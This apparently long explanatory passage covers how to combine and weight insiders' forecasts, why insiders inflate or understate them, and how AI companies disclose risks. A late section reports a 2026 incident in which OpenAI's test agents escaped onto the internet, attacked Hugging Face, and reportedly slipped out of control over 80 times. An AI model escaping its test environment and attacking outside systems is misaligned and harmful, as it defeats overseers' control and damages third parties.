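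Past forecasts are a better guide, but a short record can mislead. Suppose two insiders' typical errors are 10 and 12 MW, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The best weights are 59% and 41%, which give a combined error of 7.7 MW. Equal weights give 7.8 MW, so even knowing their typical errors exactly would reduce the combined error by less than 2%. After ten questions, the worse forecaster would still look better about 29% of the time. Weights based on squared errors from those ten questions would give a typical error of about 8.0 MW, slightly worse than equal weights.

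Unequal weights help much more when people's abilities differ widely. If two insiders' errors were 10 and 30 MW, the best weights would cut the combined error from 15.8 to 9.5 MW, and ten questions would nearly always be enough to tell who was better.

Organizers also have to decide whether to average the experts' quantiles, such as the ends of their ranges, or their probabilities. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert whose 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another whose range runs from 10 to 11. Averaging the quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities spreads the forecast from 0 to 11, which reflects the disagreement. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that,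 across 33 expert panels, averaging quantiles produced forecasts that failed a calibration test at the 5% level in 18 panels, while averaging probabilities did so in one.

Averaging experts' distributions instead of their medians can also improve the central estimate. Cooke and colleagues describe 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to the true figure of 200.

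### Cooke's Classical Model

The Classical Model replaces equal weights with weights based on performance. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out the calculation in full:

1. Each person gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for a set of calibration questions, traditionally about ten.
2. The organizer counts how many outcomes fall in each of the four bins that the quantiles create, and calculates the *calibration score*, the p-value described earlier (higher is better).
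3. For each question, the organizer finds the smallest interval that contains everybody's quantiles and the outcome, then extends it by 10% at each end. If rᵢ is the share of this reference range that lies in bin i, and pᵢ is the bin's stated probability (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05), the *information score* is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), averaged over the questions.
4. Anyone whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off gets no weight.
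5. Everyone else gets a weight proportional to calibration score × information score.

The combined forecast is the weighted average of the people's probability distributions.

Suppose an engineer and a site manager each forecast what percentage of the servers in ten new halls will be running on a given date. The organizer uses 0 to 100% as the reference range. For simplicity, assume that the engineer's quantiles are always 30, 50 and 70%, and the manager's are always 40, 50 and 60%. The engineer's four bins then cover 30, 20, 20 and 30% of the reference range, so the information score is

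2 × 0.05 ln(0.05 / 0.30) + 2 × 0.45 ln(0.45 / 0.20) = 0.55

| | Engineer | Site manager |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 80% | 20% |

If the engineer then gives a 20% chance that an eleventh hall will open by June and the manager gives 70%, the combined forecast is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 70%, or 30%. Equal weights would give 45%.

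The manager's ranges are half as wide and score about twice as high for information, but this offsets only a small part of the manager's poorer calibration. Cooke designed the method so that calibration affects the weights more than information does. Within a panel, information scores usually differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands.

The weights are also very sensitive to a few outcomes. If the manager's counts had been 3, 2, 2 and 3, with two more outcomes outside the ranges, the calibration score would have been 0.0018 and the weight about 0.5%. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who state the same ranges for ten questions and differ only in four of their medians. The expert who gets those four exactly right scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83, because the method counts an outcome equal to the median as falling below it.

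Hanea and Nane conclude that such a difference means little, and suggest treating any calibration score above about 0.05 as good. But the weights depend on this difference, so the expert with four perfect answers would get less than half the other's weight. This is a defect when there are only ten questions, and they recommend at least 15 in most cases.

*Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) describes three ways to choose the cut-off. The organizer can set it at a conventional level such as 0.05, set it so low that everyone counts, or try different values and keep the one whose combined forecast scores best on the calibration questions. The last option typically leaves only one or two people with any weight. The cut-off is partly meant to encourage honesty, because with one in place, people who answer many questions get their highest expected score by stating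 what they believe.

Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes in which nine experts answered 13 calibration questions. The experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to less than one in a hundred million, and two experts got all the weight. The combined forecast from those two had a calibration score of 0.93, against 0.04 when all nine were weighted equally. The two methods still gave similar median estimates of the damage. In practice, they differed mainly in their ranges, which were about a third wider with equal weights.

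### Tests of performance weights

In Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, only 87 of about 320 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, and a third scored below 0.0001. In about a fifth of the panels, no expert scored above 0.05. Because experts differed so much, there was ample room to improve the combined forecast by weighting them by performance, and this scored better than equal weighting in all but one panel. In Cooke's larger set of 58 panels, performance weighting scored better in 53.

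Those comparisons are *in-sample*: they used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, which favors performance weights. For an *out-of-sample* test, Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the questions, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 panels, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Cooke and colleagues later repeated the test on 49 panels, and performance weights did better in 42.

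The advantage of performance weights came from narrower ranges. In the 49 panels, the average out-of-sample calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so neither score is bad. In the 33 panels, performance weights had about twice the information score of equal weights, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide. A user who mainly fears surprises might reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights give.

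The test is also rather weak for any single panel. With ten calibration questions, each split leaves only two for testing, which is too few to measure calibration well. The results are convincing mainly because they agree across so many panels.

### Clemen's criticism and the replies

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether performance weights reward honest answers to each question and whether they work on new questions. To test the second, Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and forecast the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 panels. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do at least this well about 21% of the time.

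In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) replied that rewarding honesty on each question is a different goal from finding accurate and informative combinations. On the second point, Cooke checked half of Clemen's panels and confirmed the numbers, but reported another test that was more favorable to performance weights. This test split the questions in half in 13 panels and used each half to forecast the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons, which Cooke calculated would happen by chance about one time in 800. That calculation treats the two halves of a panel as independent, although the same experts answered both. Performance weights won both halves in nine panels, lost both in two and split the other two. If the split panels are left out, chance would produce at least nine wins in the remaining 11 about 3% of the time, which is still evidence in Cooke's favor but much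 weaker.

Cooke also argued that Clemen's method is biased, because removing a question shifts weight toward whoever answered it badly. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two experts who forecast coin tosses. One always gives heads an 80% chance, and the other always gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have equal weights and their combined forecast is 50%. If the organizer removes one toss that landed tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast then gives tails a 32% chance, and the organizer tests it on the toss that was removed.

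This example weakens Clemen's case less than it seems to, because it starts from a perfectly even record. Across many random records, a removed question is no more likely than a new one to go against the rest, so on average the test fairly evaluates weights set on one question fewer. Strictly, this holds only for scores that add up question by question. The calibration score doesn't, so some bias may remain.

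Other researchers got mixed results with Clemen's method. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 panels, but none when they extended the work to 40. Colson and Cooke point out that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ a lot from those produced by the standard software.

Cooke and colleagues then tested whether differences between experts are due to luck. They randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average calibration score would exceed 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 panels. It did in 20. They also treat this as evidence against equal weighting, but experts can differ in skill without unequal weights doing better. The insider with a typical error of 12 MW is worse than the one with 10 MW, yet weights learned from ten questions would still do slightly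 worse than equal weights.

It remains unclear how well performance weights work on the questions that panels were set up to answer, because organizers later learned the answers in only two of the 45 panels held up to 2006 and in none of the 33 after that. The weights also seem to offer only a modest gain to people who want a single number. Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error was about 32% smaller with the median of the equally weighted distributions than with an average of everyone's medians, and about 39% smaller with performance weights. (They call these improvements of 46% and 65% because they divide the larger error by the smaller.) Most of the gain therefore comes from asking for ranges and averaging the probabilities, which requires no calibration questions. Hemming and colleagues found that performance weights can improve judgments but concluded that nobody can guarantee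 this in advance.

### Scoring insiders on the quantities that matter

Near-term forecasting avoids part of this dispute. Hanea and Nane consider forecasts in the same field to be the best calibration questions, but most panels have to use other questions because the outcomes they are forecasting won't be known for decades. Insiders' forecasts can be scored within months, so an organizer who asks about five projects each quarter will have 20 scored answers per person in little more than a year, all on the kind of quantity the company cares about.

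The organizer can sensibly start with equal weights and move gradually toward performance weights as the record grows. The organizer should be wary of putting all the weight on one person, as the Classical Model did in 15 of Colson and Cooke's 33 panels when it gave each expert a single weight for all questions. On the campus, that person might have been the site manager, and the forecast would have left out what the utility planner knew about the transformer.

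The Classical Model doesn't correct for a steady bias, so it would give little weight to a manager whose forecasts are always 30% too high, even though dividing them by 1.3 would make them very useful. Such a correction is only as reliable as the record of past forecasts it is based on, and the manager's bias may change on a different kind of project.

### When colleagues share the same information

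Averaging removes only the errors that differ between people. Ten employees who have read the same construction schedule will all make the same error if the schedule is wrong.

Suppose each person's error has a standard deviation of σ and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. We can think of each error as a shared part with variance ρσ² and an individual part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging n people leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the individual part by n:

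variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent answers that the group is worth.

| Correlation between errors | 2 people | 10 people | 100 people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Ten close colleagues with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.2 independent answers. Two people from different parts of the project, with a correlation of 0.2, are worth 1.7. An organizer with a limited budget should therefore look for people with different sources of information before asking more people from the same team.

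Equal weights per person can also give one team's information too much influence. Suppose eight site staff and two utility planners answer, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 within each team and 0.1 between teams. A simple average gives the site team 80% of the weight. Averaging within each team first, then across the two teams, makes the typical error about 10% smaller. Performance weights don't solve this problem, because the Classical Model scores people separately. Two colleagues who always give identical answers each get full weight, so their shared opinion counts twice.

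Agreement is especially hard to interpret after a discussion. The standard deviation of the four campus estimates fell from 99 MW before the discussion to 36 MW after it. The later estimates are probably more accurate, but by less than the smaller spread suggests. All four now reflected the planner's claim that the transformer wouldn't arrive until August, so if the planner was wrong, all four would be too low. An organizer should estimate the group's error by comparing its past averages with the actual outcomes, not by looking at how closely its members agree.

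### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Majority voting and averaging can miss a fact that only a few people know. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find it without a record of each person's past accuracy. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than the group predicted.

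For example, an organizer asks ten employees whether the campus will have full grid power by June 30. Three know about the transformer and answer "no". They also know that few colleagues have heard about it, so they predict that only 20% will say "no". The other seven answer "yes" and predict that 10% will say "no".

Average prediction for "no": (3 × 20% + 7 × 10%) ÷ 10 = 13%
Actual share: 30%

The method picks "no" because it is more popular than predicted, even though "yes" has a seven-to-three majority. The method works because informed people can often guess what the uninformed will say, while the uninformed don't realize there is anything to know. Across its inventors' tests, which included questions about state capitals and art prices, it made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

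The method can't distinguish an informed minority from a misinformed one. If three employees believed a false rumor that the utility had canceled the connection, and knew that few others had heard it, they would give the same answers as an informed minority, and the method would produce the wrong forecast. It can also fail when only one person is informed. If only one of the ten knew about the transformer, 10% would answer "no" against an average prediction of 11%, so the method would select "yes".

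The organizer has to ask both questions before any discussion, because afterward people know what their colleagues think and no answer is surprising. When people can talk freely, letting the planner mention the transformer is simpler. The method seems most useful when they can't, for example among employees of rival AI laboratories who may not reveal unreleased results. Because the method chooses between fixed answers, the organizer would have to turn a numerical forecast into questions such as "Will it be above 300 MW?"

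### Combining the insiders with the trend

*Precision weighting* gives each forecast a weight inversely proportional to its variance. For example, if the trend implies that a company will open 100 MW of new capacity next quarter, with a standard deviation of 20 MW, and its insiders predict 130 MW, with a standard deviation of 15 MW, the insiders' forecast gets about 1.8 times as much weight as the trend, and the combined forecast is about 119 MW.

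Trend: 1 ÷ 20² = 0.0025
Insiders: 1 ÷ 15² = 0.0044
Weight on the insiders: 0.0044 ÷ (0.0025 + 0.0044) = 0.64
Combined forecast: 0.36 × 100 + 0.64 × 130 ≈ 119 MW

The combined standard deviation is 12 MW, smaller than either one. Cooke describes the same formula for combining climate models and says it requires independent, unbiased errors. Cooke expects the formula to work well only if people who give narrow ranges are also well calibrated, but the panels' results show that they generally aren't.

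Insiders may share a bias of unknown size, because they are sincerely optimistic or have a reason to slant their answers. If the organizer assigns that bias a standard deviation of 20 MW, the insiders' variance becomes 15² + 20² = 625, and their standard deviation is 25 MW. Their weight falls to 0.39, and the combined forecast is about 112 MW with a standard deviation of 16 MW.

Asking more insiders wouldn't remove this bias. Suppose the 15 MW error came from averaging ten people's answers, each with an independent error of about 47 MW. Asking 100 people would cut it to 4.7 MW. The forecast would then move to 128 MW without an allowance for bias, but only to about 115 MW with one.

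If past forecasts show the bias, the organizer should subtract it instead of only allowing for it. If insiders have been fairly consistently too high, by 20 MW on average, their forecast of 130 MW is corrected to 110 MW, and the combined forecast is about 106 MW. Past forecasts also show whether the stated standard deviation is reliable. A standard deviation of 15 MW implies a 90% range of about ±25 MW. If such ranges have contained only 60% of past outcomes, the true standard deviation is closer to 29 MW, and the combined forecast is about 110 MW.

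The independence assumption often fails as well, for example when one chip shortage makes both forecasts too high. A correlation of 0.5 lowers the weight on the insiders' forecast, which has a standard deviation of 25 MW, from 0.39 to 0.29 under the earlier formula for correlated errors. It also raises the combined standard deviation from 16 MW to 19 MW. At a correlation of 0.8, the insiders' forecast gets no weight.

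No formula helps much when the two forecasts are very far apart. If the insiders had said 250 MW, precision weighting with the original figures would give 196 MW, which is unlikely under both forecasts. The insiders may know about a large site that the trend can't reflect, or they may be counting something different, such as capacity under contract. The organizer should find out which before combining the numbers.

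### What energy costs suggest about the weight

Forecasts of energy costs offer a rare test of elicitation against extrapolation. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts for six energy technologies, made from various past years, with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from expert elicitations and others from two simple models, Moore's law and Wright's law. Under Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

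The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer to it. Both sets of forecasts underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. In a further comparison of forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', despite the experts' worse record.

These results suggest giving the experts a small weight. Suppose their typical error is 1.3 times the model's and the correlation between the errors is 0.7 (both figures are invented). The best weight on the experts is then about 10%. Averaging also can't remove an error that both sources make in the same direction, so to be accurate, a forecaster would have had to expect faster progress than either predicted.

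Insiders may deserve more weight than that. A site manager can see whether the transformer has arrived, while expert panels on energy consist mostly of subject experts, and the cost of solar panels depends on factories and policies around the world. One of the researchers cautioned, in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that the study covers one period and a set of related technologies. Because the same policies and markets affect all six technologies, they may amount to only two or three independent tests.

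Experts can also contribute without forecasting costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customization they need. They then used data on earlier technologies to convert those ratings into rates of cost decline. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, 83 to 100% of the projected cost range overlapped with actual costs. Similarly, an organizer could ask a site manager which equipment has arrived, then calculate the opening date from the record of similar sites. Defense contractors' monthly figures were likewise more useful than their predictions.

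## Why insiders shade, inflate or withhold their forecasts

Suppose the cloud company's head office uses the site manager's forecast to decide how many chips to send to the campus. The manager will get the blame if the chips run short but loses nothing if some are left over, so the manager has a reason to forecast a little high. This is *misreporting*, stating a forecast that differs from what one believes. It usually comes from an *outside stake*, anything a forecaster gains or loses from the forecast itself, apart from a reward for accuracy. Other outside stakes lead insiders to forecast too low or to say nothing.

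### How much a biased insider can get across

Head office could subtract the manager's usual exaggeration, but a manager who expects that will exaggerate more. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a receiver can learn from a better-informed sender in this situation. The sender makes a claim that nobody can check and that doesn't itself affect either party's payoff, which economists call *cheap talk*. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender can credibly reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

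For example, the manager knows how much capacity will be ready, while head office knows only that any amount from 0 to 100 MW is equally likely. Head office wants to send chips for exactly the amount that will be ready, and the manager wants chips for 10 MW more. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the amount sent and the amount it wants. The manager can then credibly say only whether capacity is below or above 30 MW, and head office sends chips for the middle of the reported range, either 15 or 65 MW. A manager with exactly 30 MW wants chips for 40 MW, which is 25 MW from both amounts, so either answer is equally good. Managers with less capacity prefer 15 MW and those with more prefer 65 MW, so nobody gains by lying.

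| Extra capacity the manager wants chips for | Ranges the manager can credibly report | Head office's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | Exact figure | 0 MW |
| 2 MW | 5 | 8 MW |
| 10 MW | 2 | 18 MW |
| 25 MW or more | 1 (no information) | 29 MW |

The lower ranges are narrower. When the manager wants chips for 2 MW more, the lowest range runs from 0 to 4 MW and the highest from 64 to 100 MW. A promoter who admits that a project is in trouble therefore reveals much more than one who promises that it is going well.

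These are best cases, because head office might also ignore everything the manager says, which would leave the manager no reason to say anything useful. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that both sides would prefer the version with the most ranges if they could choose before the manager learned the true figure. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when the two sides' interests coincide, and talk is worthless when their interests are directly opposed.

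The model covers a single conversation. A manager who forecasts every quarter also has a reputation to protect, which helps but can also distort forecasts. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen modeled forecasters who want to seem well informed. In the earlier example, the trend gives 100 MW, an insider's private information points to 130 MW, and the best combination is 119 MW. If the insider says 119, listeners who expect honesty will infer that the private information pointed to 130, and will later judge the insider by how close 130 was to the outcome. But the insider expects an outcome of about 119, so would rather seem to have had information pointing to 119. An honest person with that information would have said 112, so the insider says 112.

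This insider has no stake in whether capacity turns out high or low, yet still shades the forecast toward the trend. Once listeners understand this incentive, they stop believing precise numbers, and the insider can again convey only vague information. Ottaviani and Sørensen found the opposite distortion in contests where only the best forecaster wins. Forecasters gain little from being right along with everyone else, so they exaggerate how much they differ from the crowd. A cautious employee might say 112 and a commentator competing for attention might say 135, even though both believe 119.

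### Forecasts set too high

Buyers often inflate forecasts when supply is scarce. Suppose a supplier can make 100 machines, two chip makers need 80 each, and the supplier divides the machines in proportion to what each buyer requests. If both request 80, each gets 50, but a buyer who requests 160 while the other requests 80 gets 67. If both request 160, each gets 50 again, and the supplier sees demand for 320 machines when the real figure is 160. Data center developers also inflate apparent demand when they file duplicate grid requests.

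Chip makers send equipment suppliers forecasts of their needs before committing to buy. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) measured *forecast inflation* as the share of forecast orders that the buyer never placed. Suppliers gave worse service to buyers whose forecasts were unreliable, and buyers sent more inflated forecasts to suppliers with a record of poor service. Each side's punishment gave the other a reason to keep punishing, even though repeated dealing is supposed to encourage honesty.

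In *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Cohen, Ho and colleagues inferred from a supplier's behavior that it considered a canceled order about twice as costly as a delay, and holding equipment that the buyer didn't yet want about three times as costly as a delay. If a supplier loses $3 for each day a machine is early and $1 for each day it is late, its cheapest plan is to finish when there is a 75% chance that the buyer already needs the machine. The risk of cancellation is a reason to start even later. If inflated forecasts made suppliers this cautious, honest buyers also got their equipment late as a result.

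Promoters of public projects have a different stake, since they need a government's approval. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 28% across all projects and 45% for rail. Flyvbjerg's group later found that new rail lines carried, on average, about half the passengers planners had forecast.

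Flyvbjerg calls this *strategic misrepresentation* and argues that honest mistakes can't explain it. Honest mistakes should make some estimates too high and others too low, whereas nearly all of these made the project look better than it was. Planners should also have learned from experience, but cost estimates had not improved in 70 years. In interviews with the planning researcher Martin Wachs, planners, engineers and economists who had worked on American transit forecasts described having to "cook" their figures because their superiors disliked the original ones.

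### Forecasts set too low

A salesperson whose forecast becomes next year's quota has a reason to forecast low. If the salesperson expects to sell 100 units and earns $1,000 for each unit above the quota, forecasting 80 instead of 100 would earn an extra $20,000. Anyone who used such forecasts to predict the company's sales would underestimate them, and asking more salespeople wouldn't help, because they all have the same incentive.

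Listed companies gain from low expectations just before they report earnings. Suppose analysts begin the year expecting $1.10 a share, the company hints that this is too high, and they gradually come down to $0.98. If the company then reports $1.00, it has beaten expectations by two cents, though it earned ten cents less than analysts first forecast. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, found that this pattern was most pronounced when the company or its managers sold shares after the announcement, which is when a pleasant surprise is worth the most to them.

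Analysts, who are outsiders, make the published forecasts, but they have their own reason to cooperate. Ke and Yu (2006) found that analysts whose forecasts started optimistic and ended pessimistic were less likely than others to lose their jobs. They interpret this as a sign that these analysts were getting better access to management in return.

The direction of the error therefore depends on the horizon, with forecasts too high early in the year and too low near its end. A single correction factor would make either the early or the late forecasts worse. A data center manager could likewise promise an early opening to win funding, then quote a late date once the money has arrived and opening on time affects their bonus.

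Avoiding regulation is another reason to forecast low. If a laboratory must add expensive safeguards once a model can do certain things, it saves money, at least for a while, by concluding that the model can't do them yet.

### Telling misreporting from optimism

The overruns Flyvbjerg documented would look much the same if the planners had sincerely believed their estimates, as the planning fallacy predicts. Researchers have several ways of trying to distinguish honest error from deliberate misstatement.

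One way to tell deliberate shading from sincere optimism is to check whether the error changes with what the forecaster stands to gain. A manager's sincere optimism about earnings shouldn't depend on plans to sell shares, so Richardson and colleagues' result is fairly good evidence of deliberate guidance, although the link with managers' own sales does not appear in every sample. Another way is to see how people bet. Google employees bet on their own teams' deadlines without reliably profiting, which suggests that much of their optimism was sincere. The direction of the error also helps, because optimism can't explain a salesperson's forecast that is too low. The best evidence is a private forecast that contradicts the public one, but researchers seldom see both.

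Choosing projects by their estimated cost can also produce overruns, even when the estimates are honest and unbiased. Suppose every project will really cost $100 million, and estimates are equally likely to be $80, $100 or $120 million. If the government approves only projects with estimates of $100 million or less, their estimates will average $90 million and they will overrun by 11%. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau made this argument in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls – Deception or selection?* (2013). Larger estimating errors would produce larger overruns, so selection might explain a good part of Flyvbjerg's 28%. It is hard to say how much, because nobody learns what the rejected projects would have cost.

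A deeper objection is that lying and optimism may not be separate. People whose careers depend on a project tend to come to believe in it, and companies often promote the confident ones. Someone who knowingly exaggerated a figure in January may sincerely believe it by December. Sincere beliefs would then also vary with the stake, and the first test would fail. This objection is persuasive for a single forecast but less so when the stake changes quickly, because managers are unlikely to become sincerely pessimistic just before a share sale and recover soon afterward.

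Someone with a long record of forecasts can correct for a steady bias whether the insiders are lying or sincerely optimistic, as long as their incentives stay the same. But if insiders learn about the correction, liars will raise their figures to cancel it out, while optimists will go on saying what they believe. To tell them apart, an organizer could announce the correction and see whether the forecasts go up.

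### Do AI companies exaggerate or understate?

Critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating their progress to attract investors and of understating how dangerous their models are. Both could be true, since a company can gain by telling investors that its models are powerful and telling regulators that they are under control.

The companies have a clear motive to exaggerate, because they need enormous sums for computing, but the record is mixed. Amodei defended a forecast about code that had proved too high. But in the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI projected $100 billion in revenue for 2028, which implied much slower growth than it achieved over the next twelve months. A company inflating its forecasts for investors might start with revenue. The modest growth in OpenAI's projection doesn't prove it was honest, though, because a company may also like to give investors a number it can beat.

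Some critics treat even warnings about dangerous AI as advertising. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General sued OpenAI that November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the company's statements about the attack "self-serving" and blames them, along with press reports, for evoking "science fiction fantasies". It says the attack happened because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

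The advertising theory doesn't easily explain why people give the same warnings as they leave. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports on Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Former employees may still own shares, but accusing a company of recklessness seems unlikely to raise their value. Such warnings are decent evidence that the belief is sincere, but much weaker evidence that it is correct, because colleagues who have worked together for years can share a mistake.

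The evidence that companies understate danger is mostly about safeguards and accidents. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran such tests under strict control, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. According to the complaint, OpenAI later admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and has refused to give details of all the incidents. These are one side's allegations, and they concern what OpenAI said about its precautions. The complaint also acknowledges that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

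On capabilities, the best-documented case is Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. Its framing and one-sided follow-up could both have pushed the answers down. METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a questionnaire, though it found no sign of strong pressure here. The procedure favored understatement, but the survey doesn't show that anyone said something they didn't believe.

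Either accusation would have stronger support if a company gave two audiences different figures for the same quantity on the same date, because optimism could not easily explain the difference.

### Forecasts that insiders keep to themselves

In cheap-talk models, nobody can check a claim. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts these with another family, in which people can hide facts but can't lie about them. In those models, silence is informative. If a site manager could easily send a photograph of the new transformer and doesn't, head office should suspect that it hasn't arrived. This reasoning fails when people have other reasons to keep quiet. An AI researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement must withhold good and bad results alike, so an outsider can learn very little from the silence.

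Securities law gives insiders another reason to withhold forecasts. In the United States, Regulation FD generally requires a listed company that gives important information to selected investors to give it to everyone. A 1995 law protects listed companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided the forecasts carry suitable warnings, but it doesn't cover first-time share offerings. A company preparing to go public, as Anthropic was in late 2026, therefore has particular reason to be careful about publishing forecasts. These rules are less of an obstacle to a private survey, because Regulation FD exempts disclosures to people who have agreed to keep the information confidential.

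Companies can also discourage staff from publishing. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He also said that communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he is right, the published research is a selected sample of what OpenAI's researchers believed, and an outsider who read all of it would still underestimate their concern about these risks.

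### The terms on which METR saw Anthropic's survey

Outside reviewers can see more, but they usually have to accept conditions. When METR reviewed unpublished material from Anthropic, the two had a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and a small METR team discussed the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic checked the review before publication and could remove sensitive information, but METR could tell readers if it had done so. Anthropic removed nothing. It also had a general right to veto publication, which METR wants to eliminate from future reviews.

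A company's veto over a review can mislead readers even if the company never uses it, because the reviewer may soften the draft to avoid a veto. METR's review was quite critical, so METR can't have softened it much. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared and could have drawn their own conclusions.

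METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had different terms. The companies had no right to approve the report. However, until a company had approved the use of its unpublished information, it could leave the project without any announcement if it disliked the findings. The companies could also redact or anonymize their own information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

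METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its choices. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Any reviewer might leave out such a claim, but a reviewer who leaves out only the unflattering ones will make the report slightly too favorable.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

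In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had brought in METR for that investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information. They disputed this on October 8 in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the company's safety oversight groups and in posts on X.

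| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way Korbak communicated with METR | Talking to METR was the job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations, with a hint of leaked company secrets | Never shared company secrets, removed sensitive details first and kept managers informed |
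| Wang | Opening an executive's email | Had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes |

Korbak and colleagues also denied being the source of a September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model. They wrote that the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation and that conduct considered normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next.

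OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that each of the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside auditors. METR declined to comment. OpenAI did not disclose its specific reasons for the firings, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

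Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without harming people's privacy, and the researchers may have followed the rules as they understood them. Both could be true if the rules were unclear. The researchers worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but that has not happened so far, and METR was among four outside assessors that signed agreements with the company on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

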